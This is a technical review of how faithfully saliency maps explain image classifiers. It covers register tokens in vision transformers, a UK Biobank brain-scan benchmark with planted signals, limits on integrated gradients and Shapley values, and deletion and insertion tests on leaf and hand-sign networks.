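The last row of the table suggests that the problem extends beyond the high-norm tokens. A single randomly chosen ordinary token was enough to identify the image's class, out of 1,000, 65.8 per cent of the time. The patches in this model are only 14 pixels wide and often show background, so ordinary tokens must also hold considerable information from elsewhere in the image.

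Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They found a wider gap on ImageNet for the largest DINOv2 model (68.3 per cent for high-norm tokens and 50.0 per cent for ordinary ones) and the same pattern in smaller OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. But in DINOv2-L, some bright spots in the attention map had no unusually large norm, so searching by norm would miss them.

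The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of transformer. In PVT, which shrinks its grid in stages, high-norm tokens predicted their own position perfectly but predicted the image's class less well than ordinary tokens did. In Swin, which limits attention to windows, high-norm tokens predicted the class only slightly better than ordinary tokens did (76.2 per cent against 74.1).

### Registers, and outliers that can be moved

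To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues gave the network a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. They start from learned values, and the network discards them at the output. In models trained with registers, the high norms disappeared from the patch tokens and occurred only in the registers. One register was enough to clear the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps, though most of the experiments used four. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent transformer design, includes four by default.

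DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only slightly, from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. LOST improved far more with DINOv2, and its rate of correct localisation on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent. With OpenCLIP, that rate fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent.

Registers removed the outlier tokens without making the ordinary patch tokens more local. A linear classifier recovered the position of ordinary tokens 66.3 per cent of the time without registers and 65.8 per cent with them.

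Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found how to control where the outliers form. In an OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer were consistently very active at the patches that became outliers. Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the bright spot in the attention map then appeared at the chosen patch, and they could arrange the spots in the shape of a heart.

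They could also move the outliers into an extra, untrained token, which they call a test-time register, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 per cent. When they switched the neurons off altogether, it fell by about 20 per cent, so accuracy depends on the outliers but not on where they are. Similarly, in our earlier example, moving the grass activity to another corner changed the map but not the score.

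CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone has written a misleading word on it. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that such attacks succeeded 50.5 per cent of the time, but only 7.5 per cent after they moved outliers onto the text. Covering the text with its average colour lowered the rate about as much, to 7.6 per cent. An outlier therefore seems to erase the information from its own patch, so a bright mark there on a saliency map is poor evidence that the pixels beneath it mattered.

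### Whether the network uses what the tokens contain

Like Fong and Vedaldi's learned weights, these linear classifiers don't show whether the network uses the information. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this by replacing registers throughout DINOv2 and DINOv3. Zeros disrupted the attention patterns more with each layer, but average values preserved them, even though averages also remove whatever the registers held about the particular image. Much of the damage from zeros may therefore come from giving the network values that never occur in normal use.

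Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, dispute that outliers hold global content. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent each token with a few active features, and found mostly texture and background in high-norm tokens. But they studied DINOv2-small, in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37 per cent of tokens with the largest norms, which may therefore have been ordinary tokens.

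Their results for registers are also hard to interpret. Removing the five most active features reduced the similarity to the network's normal representation by 48 per cent, and removing the five least active reduced it by 47 per cent, so what the features represented made little difference. Replacing one of the four registers with its average had almost no effect, but replacing two caused a drop of about half. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that averages preserve attention patterns, though the two experiments measured different things.

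Registers hold some information about the particular image. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder to rebuild photographs from four registers alone. It recovered some of the colour and texture but lost much of the objects and layout. Registers may still hold enough information to identify an object's class, even if they don't hold enough to reconstruct its appearance.

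Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) report the most relevant experiment for ordinary classifiers in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*. In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, they measured how closely each patch token resembled the class token, which serves as the network's summary of the image. The closest matches were mostly background patches. Masking the best-matching half of the patches in the image did not reduce accuracy, while masking the 70 per cent that matched worst reduced it by up to 60 per cent.

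Shi and colleagues' explanation is that attention spreads information about the object into the background from the start of training. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer, the patch that best matched the class token fell inside the object's box in 59.8 per cent of images, up from 50.1, but accuracy dropped from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. A patch that resembles the class token may also not have contributed to it, since both tokens may have drawn on the dog independently.

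### A dog stored in the sky

A small example shows how moving information between tokens affects different kinds of saliency map. A photograph has four patches, with sky at the top left and a dog at the bottom right. Each token has a single channel representing "dog", and the tokens start as (0, 0, 0, 4). In the attention layer, the sky token's attention weights are 0.8 on the dog token and 0.2 on itself, and the values are the activations themselves. The sky token therefore becomes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2. If we leave the others unchanged, the tokens are now (3.2, 0, 0, 4).

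The head reads only the sky token, with a weight of 1, so the score for "dog" is 3.2. Multiplying gradient and activation position by position, as HiResCAM does, gives (3.2, 0, 0, 0). This is correct for the tokens, because the sky token supplied the whole score. But the map highlights the sky when it is laid over the photograph, even though covering the sky's pixels would leave the score at 3.2 and covering the dog would reduce it to 0.

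Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and gives (0.8, 0, 0, 1), in which the dog is slightly brighter than the sky. This map looks better only because averaging gives weight to the dog token, which the head doesn't use. The map would be the same if the sky token's 3.2 had come from another part of the picture.

In a real transformer whose head reads only the class token, the patch tokens after the last attention layer have no effect on the score, so their gradient is zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. We therefore have to use an earlier layer, where the gradient usually differs between tokens and the averaging error can occur.

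Tokens with unusually large norms can also dominate the map. The map's value at each position is a weighted sum of the token's entries, so a token with ten times the norm of another gets ten times the value if both point in the same direction. Rescaling the map then makes the other positions darker. Transformers contain normalisation steps that bring tokens to a similar size, so the map may depend heavily on whether we compute it before or after one of these steps.

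Attention maps usually show how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the last layer. If the class token gets information about the dog from the sky token, this map highlights the sky too. But a token can also receive high attention while contributing very little to the class token. Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's outliers were clearly visible in the quantities that determine attention weights, but not in the values $v_s$ that the weights multiply.

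For this reason, *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining models that generate text about images, relies on the gradient of the attention weights. It reports, with example images, that outliers receive strong attention but have a negligible gradient for the predicted word. *LeGrad* (2024) also uses gradients of attention maps, and *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) credits it with filtering out the spots. Filtering is right when an outlier contributed nothing, but a method that removed the sky from our example just because it looked like an artifact would remove all the evidence the head had used.

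We can also try to trace the information back to its source with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. In the example, it follows the head's input from the sky token back to the dog, but the usual version assumes that half of each token comes from its own previous content. The sky therefore gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the dog gets 0.4. The sky is brighter even though its original activation was zero, because attention weights don't record what the tokens contained.

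Methods that trace the score itself do better here. With the attention weights held fixed, multiplying the gradient by the original activations gives (0, 0, 0, 3.2), which puts the whole score on the dog. But the attention weights also depend on the image. If the weight on the dog rises by 0.16 for each unit of dog activation, the full derivative is 0.8 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.44. Multiplying this by the dog's activation of 4 gives 5.76, much more than the score of 3.2.

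DAVE therefore splits each layer's derivative into two parts. The first is the transformation the layer applied to this input, and the second comes from how that transformation would change with the input. DAVE keeps only the first part, which is 3.2 in our example. It also averages over slightly shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the image, because tracing back to pixels through a transformer tends to leave a grid pattern from the patches.

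Registers wouldn't fix the token map in the example. If a register held the 3.2 and the sky token didn't, the map over the patches would be (0, 0, 0, 0), because a register doesn't correspond to any part of the photograph. Tracing back to the original activations would still mark the dog. A cleaner token map may therefore mean only that the map no longer shows the misplaced evidence.

### Attribution quality with and without registers

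The published comparisons measure how well maps match the object. Jiang and colleagues turned the class token's attention map into an outline and compared it with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Overlap with object | Pixels correctly labeled |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 |
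| DINOv2, test-time register | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 40.0 | 74.2 |

Test-time registers improved the overlap for OpenCLIP but hardly changed it for DINOv2, and trained registers made it worse. Shi and colleagues found no benefit from registers when they measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lay inside the object's box. It did in 42.7 per cent of images for a transformer trained on labels, 41.5 per cent for one with registers and 68.4 per cent for a ResNet. The large gains with LOST therefore don't extend to every method of locating the object.

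None of this tests faithfulness. Removing patches is a more informative way to do that. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) masked 196 patches one at a time, starting with either the most or the least important according to each map, and compared how quickly the network's performance fell. On ImageNet, the difference between the two orders was 0.269 for attention rollout, 0.340 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.382 for the paper's own method, BiCAM. We would expect rollout to score low if attention often marks the wrong patches, but the experiment didn't vary registers, so we can't tell whether outliers were responsible.

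Nobody seems to have published a deletion test that compares maps from the same transformer with and without registers. Test-time registers would suit this comparison because they leave the trained weights unchanged, whereas training with registers produces a different network. The test would need to remove pixels rather than tokens. In our example, deleting the sky token sharply lowers the score, which would seem to confirm the map, but covering the sky in the photograph does not change the score.

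## Brain scans with the signal in one region or in several

Evidence can also be spread across the image itself. Many brain diseases affect several regions, so a complete map of a scan would have to mark all of them. We can test whether a map does this only if we know which regions the network needed. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested saliency methods on about 45,000 brain scans, using prediction targets designed to depend on regions they had chosen.

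They also showed why such a test was needed. They trained a network to estimate people's age from a scan, then compared its maps for 142 multiple sclerosis patients and matched healthy people. In maps from Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, the fluid-filled ventricles counted more toward the estimated age in patients than in healthy people. In maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, they counted less. Siegel and colleagues say that both accounts can't be true. That is slightly too strong, because SmoothGrad and relevance propagation measure different things. But DeepLIFT and gradient times input divide up the output, as relevance propagation does, and they still gave the opposite result from it.

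### Making one region carry the signal

UK Biobank, a large British health study, provides measurements of each volunteer's brain, such as the volume of the hippocampus. Measurements of different brain regions tend to vary together because they all depend on head size, age and the scanner. A network trained to predict hippocampal volume could therefore estimate it from the ventricles. If a map then marked the ventricles, we couldn't tell whether the map was wrong or the network had used them.

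Siegel and colleagues changed the measurements but not the scans. To correct hippocampal volume, they computed the principal components of the measurements of deep brain structures, excluding all measurements of either hippocampus. These components are the patterns that account for most of the variation. They then predicted hippocampal volume from the components with linear regression and kept the residual. If the regression predicts a volume of 4.1 cubic centimetres and the actual volume is 3.9, the network has to predict −0.2.

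They did this for ten measures, choosing the number of components by eye so that the correction best confined each measure's correlations to its own region. The brain stem needed 15 components, and the surface area of the gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe, needed 425.

To check the result, they set the region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the masked scans. With whole scans, a network's predictions accounted for 74 per cent of the variation between people (an R² of 0.74) in the corrected brightness of the right pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain. With the pallidum masked, R² fell to 0.00. R² after masking was 0.04 or lower for nine of the ten measures, but for the brain stem it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31.

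This is stronger evidence than an ordinary deletion test, because the new networks had a chance to learn the signal from elsewhere and the masked scans resembled their training data. It is less clear how precisely the check locates the signal, because the main description gives the mask a margin of 20 mm around the region, but the appendix gives 2 mm. A 20 mm margin around the pallidum would also remove most of the neighbouring putamen, so the check could only narrow the signal down to that part of the brain.

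### Four stages and three scores

The first stage used the ten corrected measures, each with the signal in a single region. In the second stage, Siegel and colleagues combined pairs of measures into two "artificial diseases". People had the first disease if their gyrus rectus had a large area (above the 60th percentile) and their caudate, another deep structure, had a small volume (at or below the 40th). The second disease combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. For each disease, the researchers excluded people in the middle fifth on either measure and used everyone else without the disease as controls.

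The networks diagnosed the two diseases with 83 and 80 per cent accuracy. About a quarter of people had each disease, so always answering "control" would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Measuring only one of the two regions wouldn't help much. Among people with a small caudate, about half have the disease, so even a perfect measurement of the caudate would give only about 75 per cent accuracy. The networks must therefore have used both regions, at least for some people.

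The third stage uses white matter hyperintensities, bright patches that become more common with age and are associated with stroke and dementia. A network predicted their total volume with an R² of 0.93. The patches are scattered differently in each brain, and an automatic program had outlined them in every scan. In the final stage, a network estimated age. There is no known set of decisive voxels (three-dimensional pixels) for age, so Siegel and colleagues compared the 17 highest-ranked of 101 brain regions in each map with 17 regions that an earlier study had linked to ageing. About three would match by chance.

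They used three scores:

- *Relevance mass accuracy* is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the correct region or regions, ignoring signs.
- The *true positive rate* is the percentage of maps in which the correct region ranks among the top three. Chance would give about 3 per cent.
- The *false positive rate* is how often a map has strong marks well away from the correct region. Siegel and colleagues widened the region by 2 cm and counted marks outside it that exceeded the 99th percentile of the values inside.

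Before scoring the brain maps, they smoothed them slightly and kept only roughly the brightest 1 per cent of values.

### Grad-CAM on a single region

The table gives true positive rates in per cent for eight of the measures. Siegel and colleagues computed Grad-CAM after each of the network's four groups of layers, and group 4 is the usual choice.

| Corrected measure | Grad-CAM, group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | SmoothGrad |
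|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 1 | 20 | 90 | 71 | 99 |
| Putamen, brightness | 2 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Caudate, volume | 5 | 27 | 8 | 84 | 100 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 4 | 6 | 65 | 6 | 99 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 3 | 9 | 4 | 68 | 99 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 1 | 13 | 18 | 61 | 99 |

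Grad-CAM's results were very uneven, although Siegel and colleagues conclude that it consistently failed. At the last layer, it found four of the eight regions in more than 60 per cent of maps, far above chance, but almost never found two of the others. No layer worked for all the measures, and a user who did not already know where the signal was would have had no way of knowing when to trust the map.

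Relevance propagation erred differently, by marking places far from the region. This table gives the lowest and highest false positive rates, in per cent, among the four versions tested.

| Corrected measure | Relevance propagation | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 11–45 | 1 |
| Putamen, brightness | 26–48 | 1 |
| Caudate, volume | 29–59 | 0 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 41–72 | 0 |
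| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 86–99 | 4 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 63–86 | 22 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 23–35 | 5 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 8–22 | 2 |

### What happened with several regions

Siegel and colleagues found that the methods ranked in much the same order in the later stages. SmoothGrad had high relevance mass accuracy for the artificial diseases and located the scattered lesions best, although its outlines in individual brains were less sharp than for single regions. Grad-CAM's maps remained poorly aligned with the lesions. Relevance propagation did relatively well on the ventricles, which are large and stand out clearly, but still highlighted other areas. For age, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped well with the regions known from earlier research. A second network type, DenseNet-121, gave the same overall pattern.

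Grad-CAM missed the putamen and the short insular gyrus even when one region contained the whole signal, so having the signal in several regions can't be the only reason it fails. Spreading the signal may make the failure worse, but we can't tell from the scores by how much.

The scores can rank methods within a task, but they can't show that one task was harder than another, partly because relevance mass accuracy depends on the size of the correct area. A completely uniform map scores 1 per cent if the area fills 1 per cent of the brain, and 3 per cent if we add a second region that fills another 2 per cent. An artificial disease could therefore score higher than its component regions just because its target is larger. Siegel and colleagues also widened the other regions by 2 mm before scoring but not the lesions, so smoothing could lower the lesion scores by pushing some of the brightness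 of a correct map outside a small lesion.

The study's main chart rescales the scores within each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. This makes the ranking easy to see but hides how far apart the original scores were.

Relevance mass accuracy also can't show whether a map is complete. If a map for the first artificial disease puts all its brightness on the caudate and none on the gyrus rectus, it scores 100 per cent, although the network needed both. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* similarly argues that explanations computed after training often show enough evidence to support a prediction without fully explaining it.

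We could measure the effect of combining regions by counting how often Grad-CAM finds both in the same map. At the last layer, it found the gyrus rectus in 61 per cent of maps and the caudate in 84 per cent when each was tested alone. If its successes in the two regions are independent, we would expect it to find both in about 51 per cent of maps for the artificial disease. A much lower figure would suggest that combining the regions had made the task harder, though the change from predicting a quantity to making a diagnosis could also lower it.

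### Regions used only as context

The correction creates another difficulty, because the network may need to look at the rest of the brain to predict how large the hippocampus is compared with the size those other regions would suggest.

Suppose the hippocampus measures 4, of which 3 is due to head size and 1 is specific to this person, so the corrected measure is 1. A second region reflects only head size and measures 3. The network can get the corrected measure by subtracting the second value from the first, 4 − 3 = 1. The second region is a suppressor variable, which has no relationship with the target by itself but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another measurement.

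The masking check can't detect this. With the hippocampus masked, the remaining region shows only head size, so R² is 0, just as it would be if the network never used that region. Masking that region instead would work better. If head size and the personal part vary equally and independently, a network given only the hippocampus can reach an R² of 0.5, while one given both regions can reach 1.

A faithful map of this network should mark both regions. Gradient times input gives (4, −3), which puts 4/7, or 57 per cent, of the map's brightness in the hippocampus. The gradient alone is (1, −1), which puts 50 per cent there. A map that marked only the hippocampus would score 100 per cent but omit one of the two regions the network used.

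Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their supplement, but argue that suppressor variables are a technical detail of the model and that medical maps should favour regions directly related to the target. A doctor looking for signs of disease might agree, but someone checking how the network works would want to see the context too. The main text still treats any mark outside the target region as an error by the method.

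Context is unlikely to explain the whole result. It might account for some of the distant voxels that relevance propagation marked, but a faithful map should still rank the target region highly, and Grad-CAM's maps almost never did for two measures. SmoothGrad produced few false positives, but the networks could still have used context. A network can estimate head size from many thousands of voxels that each have only a tiny effect, and those voxels would disappear from the map when only the brightest values are kept.

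### Whether brain scans are to blame

Siegel and colleagues think the methods failed because they were designed for photographs. To test this, they ran the same methods on 7,769 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, using a two-dimensional version of the same network. Grad-CAM and relevance propagation scored well and SmoothGrad scored lower, the reverse of their order on the brain scans.

The photograph and scan tests differed in more than the kind of image. The networks for the photographs chose among classes, while most of those for the scans predicted a quantity. The correct area was the outline of the object in the photographs, but in the single-region scans it was where the signal had been shown to be. The PASCAL VOC tests showed that a less faithful map can match object outlines better, so the reversed order doesn't show that Grad-CAM was more faithful on photographs.

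Siegel and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation for Grad-CAM: the last layer represents complex objects built from simpler parts, whereas a lesion is just a bright patch that earlier layers may represent better. If so, an earlier layer should give better maps. Group 3 did for the pallidum and hippocampus, but the average true positive rate fell from 38 per cent at group 4 to 23, 14 and 3 per cent at successively earlier groups. The explanation could still be right, because the gradient can vary between positions in earlier layers, and Grad-CAM's averaging of it may have made those maps worse. Running HiResCAM, which doesn't average the gradient, on the same layers would help show whether averaging caused the drop.

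A ResNet normally has a pooled linear head, so whatever determined the prediction must have been present in the last layer, and Grad-CAM's map of that layer is exact before the ReLU. If the map misses the right region, either something must have gone wrong at the ReLU or later, or positions in the layer must not correspond to the parts of the brain beneath them.

The ReLU is one possible cause. Suppose four positions contribute (−6, 1, 1, 1) to the prediction for someone whose caudate, at the first position, is unusually small. The ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 1, 1), so the caudate disappears from the map. Siegel and colleagues ignored signs when scoring the maps, but standard Grad-CAM has already removed the negative values by then. They raise a similar concern about relevance propagation rules that discard negative effects. The results for the artificial diseases don't settle whether the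 ReLU is a cause, because the network has a single output for them too, and most people are controls, for whom the decisive evidence may be negative.

The last layer is also very coarse. In *ICAM* (2020), which applied Grad-CAM to UK Biobank scans, the last grid had only 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 positions for the whole volume. Siegel and colleagues suggest that small features get lost at such a resolution, but in their own results Grad-CAM didn't consistently find larger regions more often. They paired measures of the same type, one for a smaller region and one for a larger region. Grad-CAM found the small pallidum in 71 per cent of maps and the larger putamen in 0 per cent, and it found the caudate far more often than the larger hippocampus. In the other two pairs, it found the larger region slightly more often.

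A region's location relative to the grid may matter more. Several regions can share a grid position, and those closest to its centre may rank highest once the map is enlarged. Shifting the scans by half a grid position would test this, because it should change which regions Grad-CAM finds.

Information may also have moved between positions. We could check by altering the putamen in a scan and recording which positions in the last layer change most. If those positions lie over another part of the brain, Grad-CAM may be marking the right activity in the wrong place. Until someone runs such tests, the mismatch between photographs and brain scans is a plausible explanation, but its mechanism hasn't been demonstrated.

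The evidence about relevance propagation is somewhat better. Its most basic version, gradient times input, performed well, so the more elaborate rules are probably the problem. Siegel and colleagues suspect that these rules favour sharp boundaries and exaggerate extreme brightness. Two of the four versions they tested use a "flat" rule in the first layer, which shares relevance equally among its inputs regardless of their brightness. Both had fewer false positives than their counterparts for all eight measures, which fits the suspicion about brightness, but their false-positive rates were still well above SmoothGrad's.

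### Other medical tests

Earlier medical studies usually compared maps with places that experts had marked. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used chest X-rays with boxes drawn around signs of pneumonia. It measured overlap by the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. When a trained network's weights were replaced with random ones, the overlap fell sharply for Grad-CAM but didn't fall significantly for the input gradient and two methods based on integrated gradients. Maps can therefore overlap somewhat with the boxes even when the network is untrained.

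Arun and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps for two different types of network, while SmoothGrad was among the methods whose maps differed most. They treated this similarity as a strength of Grad-CAM, but faithful maps should differ if the two networks detect pneumonia from different signs. Neither result conflicts with the brain study, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still miss the region the network used.

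Some later studies seem to contradict Siegel and colleagues. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), maps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM broadly matched brain tumours in selected scans, with Grad-CAM++ giving the tightest highlights. A tumour is often a large, distinct object, much like the subject of a photograph, so Grad-CAM may well work better on tumours. As with photographs, though, matching the outline doesn't show that a map is faithful.

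*Individualized lesion-symptom mapping using explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) is closer to a test with known evidence. It used maps of white matter lesions from 821 memory clinic patients and simulated their cognitive scores, so the lesion locations that mattered were known. The attribution maps highlighted those locations, so saliency methods can work when the evidence is scattered. However, the network received maps with the lesions already marked, which made the task easier than finding lesions in a raw scan. The network predicted the patients' real cognitive scores much less well than the simulated ones, with an R² of 0.216.

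*Signal or noise* (2026) advises caution with attribution methods for electrocardiograms and recommends checks designed for each task. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) notes that a map of important voxels doesn't show which biological feature they represent, so it relates maps for brain age to measurable features of the ageing brain.

No independent group seems to have repeated the UK Biobank benchmark yet. The University of Tübingen project *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging* is intended to extend this kind of test to other network architectures. That would be especially useful for transformers, which the original study didn't cover. Several members of Siegel's team work at the institute where the project is based.

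## Leaf and hand-sign classifiers whose evidence is repeated across the image

In the brain study, people had the first artificial disease only if two regions were both unusual, so the network needed both. Photographs often contain repeated evidence instead. If mildew covers a leaf, a network may be able to recognise it from any part of the leaf, in which case no single part is necessary. Different saliency methods then assign different importance to the same part, even when they are all computed correctly.

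### Two patches, either of which is enough

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amount of evidence in two patches of an image, from 0 (none) to 1, and let the class score be

$$S = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The cap works as in the earlier example with two dogs. With both patches present, the score is 1 and the gradient for each patch is 0. Covering one patch leaves the score at 1, so occlusion also assigns each patch a value of 0.

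Integrated gradients starts from an image with neither patch and adds both at the same rate. The score reaches 1 halfway through and then stays there, so each patch receives 0.5. Shapley values also split the credit equally, as they did for the dogs.

The zeros are correct in that a small change to a patch, or the loss of one patch, would not change the score. The patches are still relevant, since losing both would reduce the score to 0. The halves correctly divide the total between two patches with the same role, although losing one patch would not halve the score. The table compares this network with two others that also score 1 when both patches are present. Each entry is for one patch.

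| Score | Gradient | Loss when covered | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Score with this patch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2: each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1): both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish the three networks, although covering a patch has no effect on one of them and destroys the score of another.

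### A limit on integrated gradients and Shapley values

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for any method that is both linear and complete. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

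The theorem concerns questions about what the model does when one input changes by no more than a fixed amount. A user might want to know whether the output rises or falls, or whether it responds at all. Any rule for answering from the attribution has a sensitivity and a specificity, which are its success rates on models that have the behaviour in question and on models that don't. In the worst case over the possible models,

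$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin does equally well.

Suppose a model has a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and its outputs at those points are also 0 and 1. A complete method must then give the input an attribution of 1. But the output may have climbed steadily and still be rising at the actual input, it may have reached 1 early and levelled off, or it may have climbed to 2 and be falling, so that raising the input would lower the output. The attribution fixes the total change in output but does not determine how the output behaves near the actual input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any such behaviour and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both.

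The proof requires a baseline outside the range of changes in question and a class of models that includes enough piecewise linear functions. Networks with ReLUs meet the second condition. The theorem shows that a user who knows nothing more about the network has no guarantee that integrated gradients won't mislead them. It doesn't show that the method misleads on every network, and the method is exact for linear models. The theorem also doesn't cover the complete removal of a patch, as in the table, although the cause there is similar.

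The failures also occur outside contrived worst cases. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on three image collections and tested whether attribution methods could predict how the output responds to changes in single pixels. Integrated gradients, SHAP, SmoothGrad and the gradient all did about as well as guessing, even though the gradient provably answers such questions for sufficiently small changes. However, single pixels have little effect on most image classifiers, so we may not learn much about patches from this experiment.

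Their remedy is to test the network directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. In one example, finding out whether a model responds to any of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Deletion and insertion tests apply the same idea with much less computation.

### How deletion and insertion tests work

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests in their present form. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so a lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a degraded image and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better.

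A program can't remove a pixel without putting something in its place. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because a region restored onto a plain canvas has a sharp edge that can mislead the classifier. An oval region, for instance, may look like a balloon.

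Suppose an image has four equal patches, where patches 1 and 2 each contain enough evidence for a score of 1 and patches 3 and 4 are background. A map that ranks patches 1 and 2 highest gives deletion scores of 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.375. A map that ranks patch 1 highest and patch 2 lowest gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and an area of 0.875, so the deletion test reveals that the second map missed patch 2. The insertion test doesn't, because restoring patch 1 alone brings the score to 1, and both maps therefore produce 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and an area of 0.875.

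Deletion detects the missing patch only if it continues long enough. After a quarter of this image has been deleted, every map still has a score of 1. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most evaluations go through all the pixels, but some stop at 50, 30 or even 3.6 per cent.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion, because they restore secondary evidence early, while sharper maps tend to do better on deletion. It treats deletion as the better test because the first altered images stay close to the original photograph.

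A random order serves as a control. In the four-patch example, its average area is about 0.71 on both tests. The two averages must be equal if both tests use the same filler, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

### Leaves, where random deletion was faster

In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. It correctly classified 99.52 per cent of the test photographs, most of which show a leaf against a uniform background. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a network to recognise 38 hand signs, and it reached an accuracy of 96.37 per cent.

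The two networks seem to share a design, because the hand-sign network has 1,690 more parameters, exactly the number its 26 additional classes would need in the last layer. Both studies tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images, but the leaf study used only 50 for its random control. The table gives the areas for deletion (lower is better) and insertion (higher is better).

| Order of pixels | Leaves, deletion | Leaves, insertion | Hand signs, deletion | Hand signs, insertion |
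|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 | 0.211 | 0.605 |

On the leaves, removing pixels at random lowered the probability faster than removing those the maps ranked highest. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the evidence being spread across the image. A leaf fills most of the frame, so removing a compact region leaves most of the diseased texture. They consider insertion more informative for such photographs, and on that test the maps beat the random order, but only by 0.03 or less.

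Spread evidence would explain why deletion guided by the maps lowered the score slowly, but the fast drop under random deletion also needs explaining. Another possible explanation is that scattered holes damage the texture everywhere at once and produce an image unlike any real leaf. Suppose a leaf consists of ten patches, and a network can recognise the disease from any patch that has at least 90 per cent of its pixels. Clearing the patches one after another does not lower the score until 91 per cent of the leaf is gone, whereas random deletion spoils all ten patches after removing about 10 per cent. Random deletion therefore lowers the score much sooner than any map that clears one patch at a time, however faithful the map is.

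Other results from the study support the rival account. Isolated missing pixels resemble noise more than blur, and the network lost an average of 36.2 percentage points of accuracy across five strengths of added noise, compared with 9.2 points across five strengths of blur.

The random controls also scored 0.225 on deletion and 0.902 on insertion. These scores should have been about equal if both tests used the same filler. Mandal and colleagues mention only a blurred baseline, but the gap suggests that deletion used a different filler, perhaps a constant colour. This gap is five times the one between Grad-CAM and random deletion, so the choice of filler may have affected the scores more than the choice of pixels to replace.

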